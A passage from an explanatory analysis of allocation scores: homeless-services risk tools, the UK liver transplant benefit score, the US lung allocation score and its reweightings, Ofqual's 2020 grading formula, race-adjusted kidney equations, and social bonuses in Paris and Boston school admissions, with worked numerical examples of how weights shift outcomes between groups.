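where $S$ is the score and $Y$ is 1 for a person who had an event. Suppose two people who had events scored 9 and 5, and two who had none scored 7 and 3. The score puts three of the four possible pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

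The VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.54. Changing the points to maximise accuracy raised it to 0.64, but that version still favoured white clients. Adjusting it to treat racial groups more equally lowered the AUC to 0.60. This final version is still a weak predictor. Of the tenth of people it ranked highest, 57% had an adverse event, compared with 49% for the VI-SPDAT.

For fairness between groups, the team used the generalised false negative rate. The ordinary false negative rate needs a cutoff that separates high risk from low. The generalised version uses the probability $p$ that the tool gives each person of having an event, and averages the shortfall among people in group $g$ who did have one:

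$$\text{GFNR}_g = E[\,1-p \mid Y=1,\ G=g\,].$$

If the tool gave three people probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30% and all three then had events, its predictions fell short of 100% by 30, 50 and 70 points, and the rate is the average, 50%. The VI-SPDAT's rate was 54% for white clients, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients. The revised scoring cut those gaps to 0.7 and 0.2 points. Misses remained common, and the team estimated that even the best tool it could build from all the county's records would have a rate of 42%.

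Raw scores can't show whether Black applicants score lower because they are in less danger. These gaps bear on that question because they compare only people who went on to have an adverse event, and among them Black clients had still received lower scores. This is better evidence of bias than a difference in average scores, but it isn't conclusive. If one group really had a lower risk, even a well-made score would rate its members lower on average, including those who later came to harm. CESTTRR also states that Black and Latino clients generally scored lower even when they were more likely to have an adverse event, which points towards bias.

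The new target has some of the faults of medical spending. Like the VI-SPDAT's emergency-services point, the county health records miss people such as Petra, who are ill but avoid hospitals. A jail booking depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person does. One emergency visit counts as much as a death. The choice of target also affects how many points each item earns. Being held by the police for more than 24 hours in the past six months earns five points, while most items earn one. That favours people whom the police detain often over people whose suffering goes unrecorded.

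Predicting from county records instead of a questionnaire would improve accuracy considerably. A model that used about 100 facts, drawn from people's use of county services as well as their questionnaire answers, reached an AUC of 0.83. But some of that improvement may come from predicting that heavy users of county services will keep using them, which is different from finding the people in most danger.

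All the results for the new scoring come from old answers to the VI-SPDAT's questions. The team then reworded most of the 19 questions it kept and tried the new version on 49 clients. The pilot found that clients were comfortable with it, but the team did not keep their answers, so it could not measure accuracy. If the gentler wording leads people to disclose more, the real accuracy and gaps could differ from the simulated ones in either direction.

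Los Angeles was slow to adopt the replacement, the LA HAT. In February 2024 The Markup reported that the homeless services authority was still using the VI-SPDAT and had given no launch date for the new tool. The authority had reduced the old score's influence by letting anyone with 8 points or more be considered for priority alongside other factors. Nithya Raman, the council member who had pressed for reform, said she would reserve judgement until she saw data on who was getting housed.

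### Survival with a new liver and without one

The Los Angeles team warned that a high risk score does not show which kind of housing a person needs, and that some people with high scores may manage with less intensive help. Britain's system for allocating livers is meant to address this problem by ranking patients by how much a transplant is expected to help them.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Ranking by need gives the liver to the patient most likely to die without it (the baseline risk described above). This keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by "utility" favours whoever would live longest with the liver, so the sickest are more likely to die waiting. Ranking by benefit uses the difference between predicted survival with the transplant and without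 it. The charity calls benefit the hardest of the three to check, because it depends on two uncertain predictions.

A working group set up in 2013 looked for the allocation method that would produce the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group recommended allocating livers by benefit in November 2014. The resulting National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018 and covers livers from donors who died of brain death, about half of the total. For each of these livers, a program uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score for adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

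The program looks only five years ahead. If $S_1(t)$ is the patient's chance of being alive after $t$ years with this liver, and $S_0(t)$ the chance without a transplant, the score is

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_1(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_0(t)\,dt.$$

Each integral is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five. The score does not count any years lived after the fifth.

Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3 years without a liver transplant and 40 with one, while a man of 65 would live 1 year without and 12 with. She would gain 37 years and he would gain 11. With a five-year horizon, both get credit for 5 years with a transplant, so she scores 5 − 3 = 2 and he scores 5 − 1 = 4. With a ten-year horizon, he would still lead by 9 to 7. She overtakes him only if the horizon is longer than 14 years. The five-year cutoff excludes the decades she would gain after that point, so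 she ranks below him because she would survive longer without a transplant.

Real patients show the same pattern. Modelling based on 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh gives these medians:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
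| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is close to the five-year maximum (1,826 days) for both age groups, so it hardly affects the ranking. Nearly all the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, despite its name. Yet median disease severity was the same in both age groups, at 56 on the standard British index, which is based on blood tests. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still below the minimum severity for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become urgently ill first.

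A patient group had warned in 2015 that a five-year cap would undercount what younger patients gain. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. In a separate fault, the first version predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A 2022 update was meant to correct the cancer fault but kept the five-year cap.

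After 2018, liver allocation shifted from younger patients to older ones. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 had previously waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap then grew to 156 days. That gap and the ratio in the BBC's headline, *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, together imply waits of roughly 210 days for the younger group and 50 for the older one. If so, most of the increase in the gap came from older patients being treated much sooner, and a smaller part from younger patients waiting longer.

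Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years and another 285 by other routes. The 133 cases disprove Trivedi's claim, but showing that younger patients have an equal chance would require knowing how many of them were waiting.

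Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more even across age groups, so the livers that moved to older patients did prevent deaths. The improvement has not held every year. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and between 6% and 12% have in the years since. The early fall is also hard to attribute to the score, because the health service switched from regional to national sharing of livers at the same time.

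Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies for the age gap: collecting longer follow-up data, requiring the program to keep recipients' ages within an agreed range, or removing age from the calculation. They like removing age least, though they think it may be the easiest option to defend to the public. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a coalition of charities asked for a review of how the score weights age and for the score to take quality of life into account.

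The official review moved away from benefit as the target. *NLOS*, PSC Support's September 2025 reply to the draft report, describes the review's main recommendations. PSC Support is a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The committee proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and more clinical facts than the existing severity index, and would not use age as an unadjusted factor. It also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, a right of appeal and a calculator that lets people work out their own score. Around the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and named the two people who would lead its implementation. The benefit score stayed in use in the meantime.

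A score based on need could still favour older patients if it measures need by the chance of dying soon and that chance is higher for older patients. The effect on young patients depends on how the score treats age and how many points it gives for years of illness that are miserable but not immediately fatal.

### Assigning homeless services by predicted benefit

The liver score compares a transplant with no transplant. Homeless services come in several kinds, from short-term help with rent to a permanent home with support from a caseworker, so officials must also decide which household gets which service. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) tested whether a large American city could reduce homelessness by reassigning the services it already had.

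They used the city's records from 2007 to 2014, when providers served eligible households in order of arrival. A statistical model estimated $p_{ij}$, the chance that household $i$ would come back to the homeless system within two years if it received service $j$. A second program then looked for the assignment that minimised the expected number of returns,

$$\min_x \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

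where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if household $i$ gets service $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each household gets one service, and no service takes more households than it has room for.

The data covered 166 weeks and about 10,000 households, of which 2,765 returned. The model's estimates were 2,855 returns under the real assignments and 2,611 under the best ones, a reduction of 244, or 8.5%. If the estimate for the best assignments is instead compared with the actual number of returns, the reduction is 154, or 5.6%. Kube and colleagues mix the two comparisons by reporting a reduction of 244 alongside 5.6%.

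The reassignment would raise the predicted risk of return for 21% of households. To see why, suppose one household has a supported flat and another is in a shelter. The first household's chance of returning is 20% from the flat and would be 30% from the shelter. The second's is 60% from the shelter and would be 25% from the flat. Swapping them cuts the expected number of returns from 0.80 to 0.55, but raises the first household's risk from 20% to 30%.

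When supply is fixed and a city ranks households by treatment effect, those most likely to lose out are the ones for whom an intensive service makes little difference. Some would do well with almost any help. Others, like Quentin, would probably return to homelessness whatever they received, so the ranking can end up taking flats away from people in the greatest danger. If those people are disproportionately disabled or mentally ill, the loss falls on a group that present policy tries to put first.

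Kube and colleagues also tried a version in which no household's predicted risk could rise by more than 5 percentage points. It achieved nearly the same total reduction while avoiding the worst individual losses. But the limit would rule out the swap in the example, so the household in the shelter would stay there with its 60% risk.

All of this depends on predictions of how households would have fared with services they didn't receive, which nobody can check directly. The model's total for the real assignments was close to the true number, but that tests only its predictions for the services households did receive. Caseworkers did not assign services at random, and if they steered the most troubled households into supported flats for reasons that the records don't capture, the model would underestimate how much those flats help. The outcome measure is also imperfect, because the records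 don't distinguish a household that moved away or gave up asking for help from one that found a home.

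## How weights raise some groups and lower others

Britain's liver score ranks patients by a single predicted quantity, but the US score for donor lungs, the Composite Allocation Score, adds up eight factors, so its designers had to decide how much each should count. It replaced an older system in March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, has changed the points twice since then, and each change moved some patients up and others down.

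### The eight factors

When a donor's lungs become available, a program scores each suitable patient out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is a weighted sum, set out in OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*. Each patient has a rating from 0 to 1 on every factor, and a factor's weight is the most points it can contribute.

| Part | Factor | Points until May 2026 | Points since May 2026 |
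|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Expected survival over the next year without a transplant (shorter earns more) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Expected survival in the five years after a transplant (longer earns more) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology (15, now 14.17) | Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| | Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 |
| | Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Patient access (25, now 23.61) | Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
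| | Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | Distance from the donor hospital (nearer earns more) | 10 | 15 |

The biology points compensate patients who can accept fewer of the available lungs than others who are equally ill. Patients with blood type O can take lungs only from type O donors, about 50% of donors. Type B patients can take lungs from 62% of donors, type A patients from 86% and type AB patients from all of them. Some patients have antibodies that make many donors' lungs unsuitable. Lungs also have to fit the chest, and donors and recipients usually differ in height by no more than about 20 cm, so very short and very tall patients match fewer donors.

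For antibodies and height, the rating depends on $p$, the share of donors a patient cannot accept:

$$r=\frac{100^{p}-1}{99}.$$

With a weight of 5, a patient who has to refuse half of all donors earns 0.45 points, one who has to refuse 90% earns 3.1, and one who has to refuse 99% earns 4.8. The curve is steep near the top because going from 90% to 99% cuts the donors a patient can accept from one in ten to one in a hundred.

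### Weight and spread

A factor with a large weight can still have little effect on the ranking if patients' ratings on it are similar. If every patient had the same rating, the factor would add the same number to every score and change nobody's place. Multiplying a factor's weight by the standard deviation of its ratings (how far they typically are from the average) gives a rough measure of its influence. As with the ten households, a factor favours one group over another only if the two groups' ratings on it differ.

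A factor with a small weight can separate patients more than one with a large weight if patients' scores on it vary more. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) describes the adults on the US lung transplant waiting list in 2023 and 2024. These patients' expected survival after a transplant had a standard deviation of 101 days out of a possible 1,826, which is only 1.4 points at that factor's weight of 25. Blood type had a weight of 5, but its standard deviation was about 2.2 points under the scale in force from September 2023, because half the patients were type O and got all 5 points while a third were type A and got 0.3.

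The 20 points for children are often decisive when a child competes with adults, but they do not change how adults rank against each other, and adults are nearly all of the patients. US hospitals performed fewer than 30 lung transplants on children in 2024, according to that year's annual report by the US transplant network and its statistical registry (OPTN/SRTR).

Points for waiting-list survival hardly separate most patients, but they can lift the few sickest above everyone else. The median patient could expect to live 328 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which earned 0.4 of the 25 points. A patient who could expect to live only 30 days earned 19.

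### Blood type O after March 2023

In the first version of the score, blood type was worth up to 5 points, but no patient could earn close to that many. The designers had used the same steep curve for blood type as for antibodies and height. Even type O patients can accept half of all donors, so on that curve they got 0.455 points, only 0.41 more than type A patients.

Before 2023, the lung allocation system first sorted patients into groups, such as those near the donor with an identical blood type, and then ranked them only within each group. This protected type O patients' access to type O lungs. Under the new score, patients of every blood type competed for those lungs on nearly equal terms, but type O patients could still accept only type O lungs.

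The designers had expected type O patients to gain, but their simulation did not screen out incompatible blood types, so it gave type O patients lungs they could not have accepted in reality. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months, while lung transplants overall rose by 15.9%.

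On September 27, 2023, OPTN changed the scale so that patients with blood type O got the full 5 points. The nominal weight stayed at 5, but type O's lead over type A grew from 0.41 points to 4.70. *Lung Continuous Distribution*, the official monitoring report on the correction (Weiss and Weibel, 2024), compares three periods of about three months each.

| | Before the score (Dec 2022 to Mar 2023) | First version (June to Sept 2023) | After the correction (Sept to Dec 2023) |
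|---|---|---|---|
| Type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86% | 77% | 89% |
| Transplants, type O | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, type O | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, type A | 329 | 422 | 452 |
| Median wait in days, type O | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Median wait in days, type A | 30 | 26 | 21 |

By the summer of 2023, the number of type O transplants had recovered, but more type O patients were waiting, so their transplant rate was still well below its old level. The correction reversed most of the fall in that rate, but type O patients were still worse off relative to type A patients than before the score, because the type A rate had risen by more than a third.

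The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. In the last period, hospitals transplanted 357 type O patients and added 380 to the list, a ratio of 94%, compared with 97% for type A. This suggests that the main disadvantage for type O patients was a longer wait, rather than a much lower chance of ever getting lungs. A longer wait is dangerous for someone with failing lungs, but the rate at which type O patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 25 per 100 patient-years to 20 and then 17, though each figure is based on 30 cases or fewer.

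Lyden and colleagues compared about six months on each side of the correction, adjusting for differences between patients, and found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%. They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from March 2023, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants, type A patients 48 fewer and type B patients 10 fewer. Roughly five fewer type O patients and four more type A patients would have died, and total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The correction therefore moved risk from one blood group to another, which is fairer if type O patients had been carrying too much of it.

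### Why distance now counts for more

The median distance between the lung donor's hospital and the recipient's also rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles in the first three months under the new score. Longer trips cost more and are harder to organise.

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in lungs placed out of sequence, meaning that staff offered them outside the ranked order. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), its board wanted shorter trips and fewer different hospitals near the top of each list, to make the list easier for staff to follow. This is a reasonable aim, since the weights have no effect on a lung that staff place without regard to the ranking. But the only evidence that the 2023 score caused the problem is a correlation in time, and OPTN does not expect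 the change to end out-of-sequence placement. The board adopted the change as an emergency measure, which a number of transplant doctors opposed, and it took effect on May 7, 2026.

The change raised placement efficiency from 10 points to 15. To keep the total at 100, OPTN multiplied every other part by 85/90, so blood type's 5 points became

$$5\times\frac{85}{90}=4.7222.$$

The weights of the other factors stay in the same proportion to one another, so two patients can switch order only if they are at different distances from the donor.

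Suppose patient X has 40 of the 90 points for everything except efficiency, and half of the efficiency points. Patient Y has 36 of the 90 but is nearer and has 85% of the efficiency points.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 + 0.50 × 10 = **45.0** | 36 + 0.85 × 10 = 44.5 |
| After | 40 × 85/90 + 0.50 × 15 = 45.28 | 36 × 85/90 + 0.85 × 15 = **46.75** |

X would have had the first offer before the change, and Y has it now, although neither patient's health has changed. Measured in the old points, the change raised the value of Y's advantage in distance from 3.5 to 5.6, so it now outweighs X's lead of 4 on everything else.

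This example assumes each patient's share of the efficiency points stays the same. But OPTN also replaced the curve that turns distance into points, and that change had a bigger effect than the new weight.

| Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) | Efficiency points, old curve (out of 10) | Efficiency points, new curve (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.75 |
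| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.75 |

OPTN raised the weight on distance by half and also changed the curve that converts distance into points. A patient 250 nautical miles away used to lead one 1,000 miles away by about 1.5 points on distance and now leads by 9.15. With the new weight and the old curve, the lead would have been 2.2 points. The published weights alone therefore don't show that the effect of distance rose sixfold for these two patients.

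The new curve can also outweigh the points that protect type O patients. Suppose a type O lung becomes available and two patients differ only in blood type and distance. One is type O and 1,000 nautical miles away, and the other is type A and 250 miles away. Before May 2026 the type O patient led by 3.2 points, but now the type A patient leads by 4.7. The cut in blood-type points accounts for less than 0.3 of that nearly 8-point swing.

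### Region and hard-to-match patients

Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) summarises a study in the journal *CHEST* that modelled the change using records of 3,917 adults at 61 transplant centres. The researchers estimated the supply of compatible donors for each patient, counting distant donors for less. Under the earlier weights, this supply was already about 30% smaller at centres in the West than in the Midwest. The new rule widened the differences between regions. Of the patients who had ranked in the top ten for a lung, 23.9% no longer did.

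Type O patients and others who are hard to match fell further in rank than the rest. A patient who can accept only one donor in ten often has to wait for lungs from far away, and the new curve deducts the most points for those offers. Patients gain if they are near many donors and their blood type, height and antibodies let them accept most local lungs.

These modelled ranks do not measure how many patients will miss a transplant. Every patient who left the top ten made room for another, and a patient in eleventh place may still get lungs if hospitals decline them for patients higher on the list. Effective supply also fell in every region in the study, but this was because distant donors were counted for less. The rule does not reduce the number of lungs.

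Official monitoring under the earlier weights is more reassuring about geography. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports no noticeable trend by location in transplant rates or waiting-list deaths, so the West's smaller supply had not produced an obvious gap in who got lungs. That may change now that patients lose many more points for distance. OPTN plans to track transplant rates by region, blood type, height and antibodies, which will test the study's predictions.

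### Height, sex and age

Height points can help women without using sex as a factor, because women are shorter on average. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early studies of the 2023 score, concludes that access appears to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with antibodies. Patients with the most antibodies were still at a disadvantage. The antibody points go to a minority of patients, since about 80% of the adults in Lyden and colleagues' data had no reported antibodies that would rule out a donor.

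Age affects the score in opposite directions. Older patients are likely to die sooner without a transplant, which earns points, but they also tend to live less long after one, which loses them. The balance moved in 2023. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* gives the formula for the previous score,

$$\text{LAS}=\frac{100\,(PT-2\,WL+730)}{1095},$$

where $WL$ is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant and $PT$ the number in the first year after one. A day on the waiting list counted twice as much as a day after the transplant. The 2023 score gave the two parts equal weight and extended the period after the transplant to five years, which on its face favours younger patients. Britain's liver score has the same horizon but favours older patients, because it subtracts expected survival without a transplant.

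Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, argued in a comment to OPTN that the score already put older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, and that the 2026 change makes this worse because these patients may need donors from a wider area. Their first claim is consistent with how the score counts survival after a transplant, though for most patients the disadvantage is modest. Under the earlier weights, someone expected to live 160 days less than the median over the five years after a transplant lost about 2 points. The new weights slightly reduce that loss, so they harm older patients as a group only if those patients are more often far from suitable donors, and the two doctors give no figures on that.

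## Adjusting scores by school, neighbourhood or social group

The US lung score gives points for a patient's own height, which happens to help women. Other scores go up or down because of a group the applicant belongs to, such as a school, a neighbourhood or a race. If $S_i$ is the score based on applicant $i$'s own circumstances and $a_g$ is the adjustment for group $g$, the ranking uses

$$S'_i = S_i + a_{g(i)}.$$

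When the number of places is fixed, the adjustment changes the result only for people near the cutoff. In the example of ten households and four flats, with equal weights, suppose the council adds 2 points to the score of every household in group A. A2 rises from 18 to 20 and takes the flat that would have gone to B3, who has 19. A1 already had a flat, and the other three households in group A still do not get one.

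### England's exam grades in 2020

Most English university offers depend on A-level grades, so these grades are in effect a score for allocating scarce places. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains the method.

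Teachers first gave each pupil the grade they thought most likely, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their grades were generous. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but, for most classes, used a formula to decide how many pupils at the school would get each grade:

$$P_{kj}=c_{kj}+r_j\,(q_{kj}-p_{kj}).$$

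Here $P_{kj}$ is the share of pupils at school $j$ who should get grade $k$ or better in the subject, and $c_{kj}$ is the share who did so in recent years. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. The term $q_{kj}$ is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade $k$ or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with the same earlier exam results, and $p_{kj}$ is the same estimate for the school's past pupils. The factor $r_j$ shrinks the adjustment if many pupils have no earlier results on record.

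In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils got a B or better. Earlier exam results implied a figure of 43.7% for this year's pupils and 38.3% for their predecessors, and $r_j$ was 0.89. The formula gives

$$42.7+0.89\,(43.7-38.3)=47.5\%.$$

The school had 35 pupils, so the 17 ranked highest got a B or better. The same calculation gave the top three an A* and the last-ranked pupil a U (a fail), whatever grades their teachers had proposed. Exam boards could then shift the grade boundaries to bring national totals into line.

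A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore have her grade capped. Suppose nobody at a school has recently done better than a B. In this year's class of 20, nineteen pupils have middling earlier results, like their predecessors, and the pupil ranked first has results in the top tenth nationally. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5% of middling pupils. She adds about 0.36 to the expected number of A* grades in the class, which rounds to zero. She adds 0.72 to the expected number of grades at A or better, which rounds to one, so she gets an A. With the same record and rank at a school that usually had one A* in a class of 20, she would have got the A*.

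People had warned of this before results day. Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) includes a warning that inequality would be "baked into the system" and that improving schools would suffer. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a commentary from the higher education think tank HEPI, reports that Ofqual announced a week before the results that schools could appeal if they had expected an unusual pattern of grades because of their pupils' abilities. Schools therefore had to show that their pupils were exceptional.

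### The exemption for small classes

The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades there. It measured the size of a class by

$$\bar n=\left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}}+\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1},$$

where $n_{\text{now}}$ is the number of pupils taking the subject this year and $n_{\text{past}}$ the number in the past results. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula decided, and in between Ofqual mixed the two. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 in its past results has a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula for 70%.

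Because teachers' grades were generous, the exemption favoured small classes. In Latin, 72% of schools fell below the lower threshold, compared with 9% in maths. The share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above in maths. Private schools tend to have small A-level classes, and their share of top grades rose the most.

| Type of school | Grades at A or A*, 2019 | Grades at A or A*, 2020 | Change in points |
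|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools started from a much higher level, though, so their top grades rose by 11% in relative terms, about the same as the 10% rise at comprehensives. Colleges, which often teach large classes, were the most clearly disadvantaged, as their top grades rose by only about 1.5%.

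### Checks for bias and the withdrawal

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) compared different social groups' 2020 results with their 2018 and 2019 results and found no systemic disadvantage. But a formula that copies each school's past results tends to pass that test, because it carries forward the old gaps between groups.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares teachers' grades with calculated grades. The calculation lowered the share of grades at C or better by 10.4 percentage points for pupils from the poorest third of areas and by 8.3 points for those from the richest third. The share at A* fell more for the richest third, by 5.9 points compared with 4.2 for the poorest. Ofqual noted that teachers tend to overestimate poorer pupils' grades by more, which could explain some of the larger cut at grade C.

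*Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study for Ofqual by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, found that 10.3% of candidates had lost three or more grades in total across their A levels. After allowing for candidates' schools and subjects, it found no evidence that coming from a poor area made this more likely. But the formula worked school by school, so allowing for the school removes from the comparison much of the disadvantage that critics complained about. Data on background were also missing for more than 40% of candidates at private schools and at sixth-form colleges, which are at opposite ends of the table above.

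Pupils received the calculated grades on August 13, 2020. About 39% were lower than the teacher's grade and 2% were higher. The UK government abandoned the method four days later, citing "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*. Each pupil then got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, and 68% of candidates had at least one grade raised.

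### The race coefficient in kidney tests

In the United States, a formula used to assess kidney patients adjusted directly for race. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), a 1999 change to the equation adjusted Black patients' results on the basis of small studies and a false theory about creatinine. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports that race-based equations raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16 to 18%.

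A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so it was a disadvantage for anyone who needed a transplant. Patients can begin to build up waiting time once their estimate falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, and waiting time raises their priority. If the equation multiplies a Black patient's estimate by 1.16, it will not show 20 until the unadjusted figure has fallen to

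$$\frac{20}{1.16}=17.2.$$

If her unadjusted estimate falls by 2 a year, she starts waiting about 1.4 years later than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result.

The US organ network, OPTN, banned race-based estimates from July 27, 2022, but the ban did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), a second rule took effect on January 5, 2023 and gave hospitals until January 3, 2024 to review their lists. If old test results showed that a Black patient would have qualified sooner without the race coefficient, the hospital had to apply to have the lost time credited.

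More than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in a study of transplants between January 2022 and June 2025, the rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings after the change and then levelled off. During the study, 7,484 of the patients with credit received a kidney. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, but kidney transplants were increasing overall, which may have hidden a loss to them, because anyone who moves up a waiting list moves ahead of someone else.

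Fewer than a third of Black candidates got any credit. Some had never seen a kidney specialist before their kidneys failed, so there was no early test to correct. Others had been tested, but the hospital couldn't find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 patients eligible for review at one hospital, 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The remedy therefore did least for patients with poor access to medical care. A questionnaire for homeless people has the same effect when it asks about diagnoses.

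### Social bonuses in Paris

Paris has used bonus points to mix pupils from different social backgrounds. Since 2008, a program called Affelnet has assigned pupils to the city's public lycées, the schools for ages 15 to 18. It ranks pupils by points, which at first included a large bonus for those on means-tested scholarships. In 2021 the city redrew the lycées' catchment areas and added a bonus that depends on the average social position of pupils at the applicant's collège, or lower secondary school.

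The Académie de Paris, the local education authority, measures segregation by the share of the variation in pupils' social position that lies between lycées:

$$R^2=\frac{\text{variance between lycées}}{\text{total variance among pupils}}.$$

It would be 0 if every lycée had the same average and 1 if pupils within each lycée were socially identical.

| | 2007 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
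| Other education authorities | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.089 |

Segregation fell by about 39% after 2019. The French policy research institute IPP (2023) likewise found that the 2021 reform reduced social and academic segregation by 30 to 40% in two years. Segregation hardly changed elsewhere, so a national trend can't explain the fall. But the new catchment areas and the new bonus started together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

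The new bonus replaced one that went only to pupils from collèges in official priority zones. In Le Monde's *A Paris, un bonus ZEP pour entrer au lycée* (2018), a representative of a parents' federation objected that some collèges outside the zones had similar problems, and asked for a bonus that rose with a school's difficulties. The Académie de Paris, in defence of its reform, published figures on the share of pupils who got one of their first three choices of lycée, and these support his objection.

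| Collège | Social index (lower is poorer) | In a priority zone | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Grange aux Belles | 107.4 | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| Léon Gambetta | 103.4 | No | 55% | 92% |
| Germaine Tillion | 101.9 | No | 60% | 93% |

Under the old rule, the best-off of these three collèges had the bonus and the other two did not.

Café pédagogique, a French education news site, reports that after the reform the intake of well-known lycées such as Charlemagne and Condorcet moved closer to the city average, while most lycées in the wealthiest areas changed less. The bonus had no effect at schools outside Affelnet, which included private schools that take state funding and, for many years, the two most prestigious public lycées, Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand. The share of scholarship pupils at those two lycées stayed near 10%, according to a second note from IPP (2023).

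### Boston's exam schools

Boston has three selective public schools with about 1,000 seventh-grade places a year. For 2021–22 only, it dropped the entrance test and divided most places between zip codes, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *New data drive review of city exam school admissions*. Each zip code's share depended on how many school-age children lived there. The city then used census data to group neighbourhoods into eight socioeconomic tiers, and applicants competed only with others in their tier. Applicants could earn bonus points for attending a high-poverty school or living in public housing.

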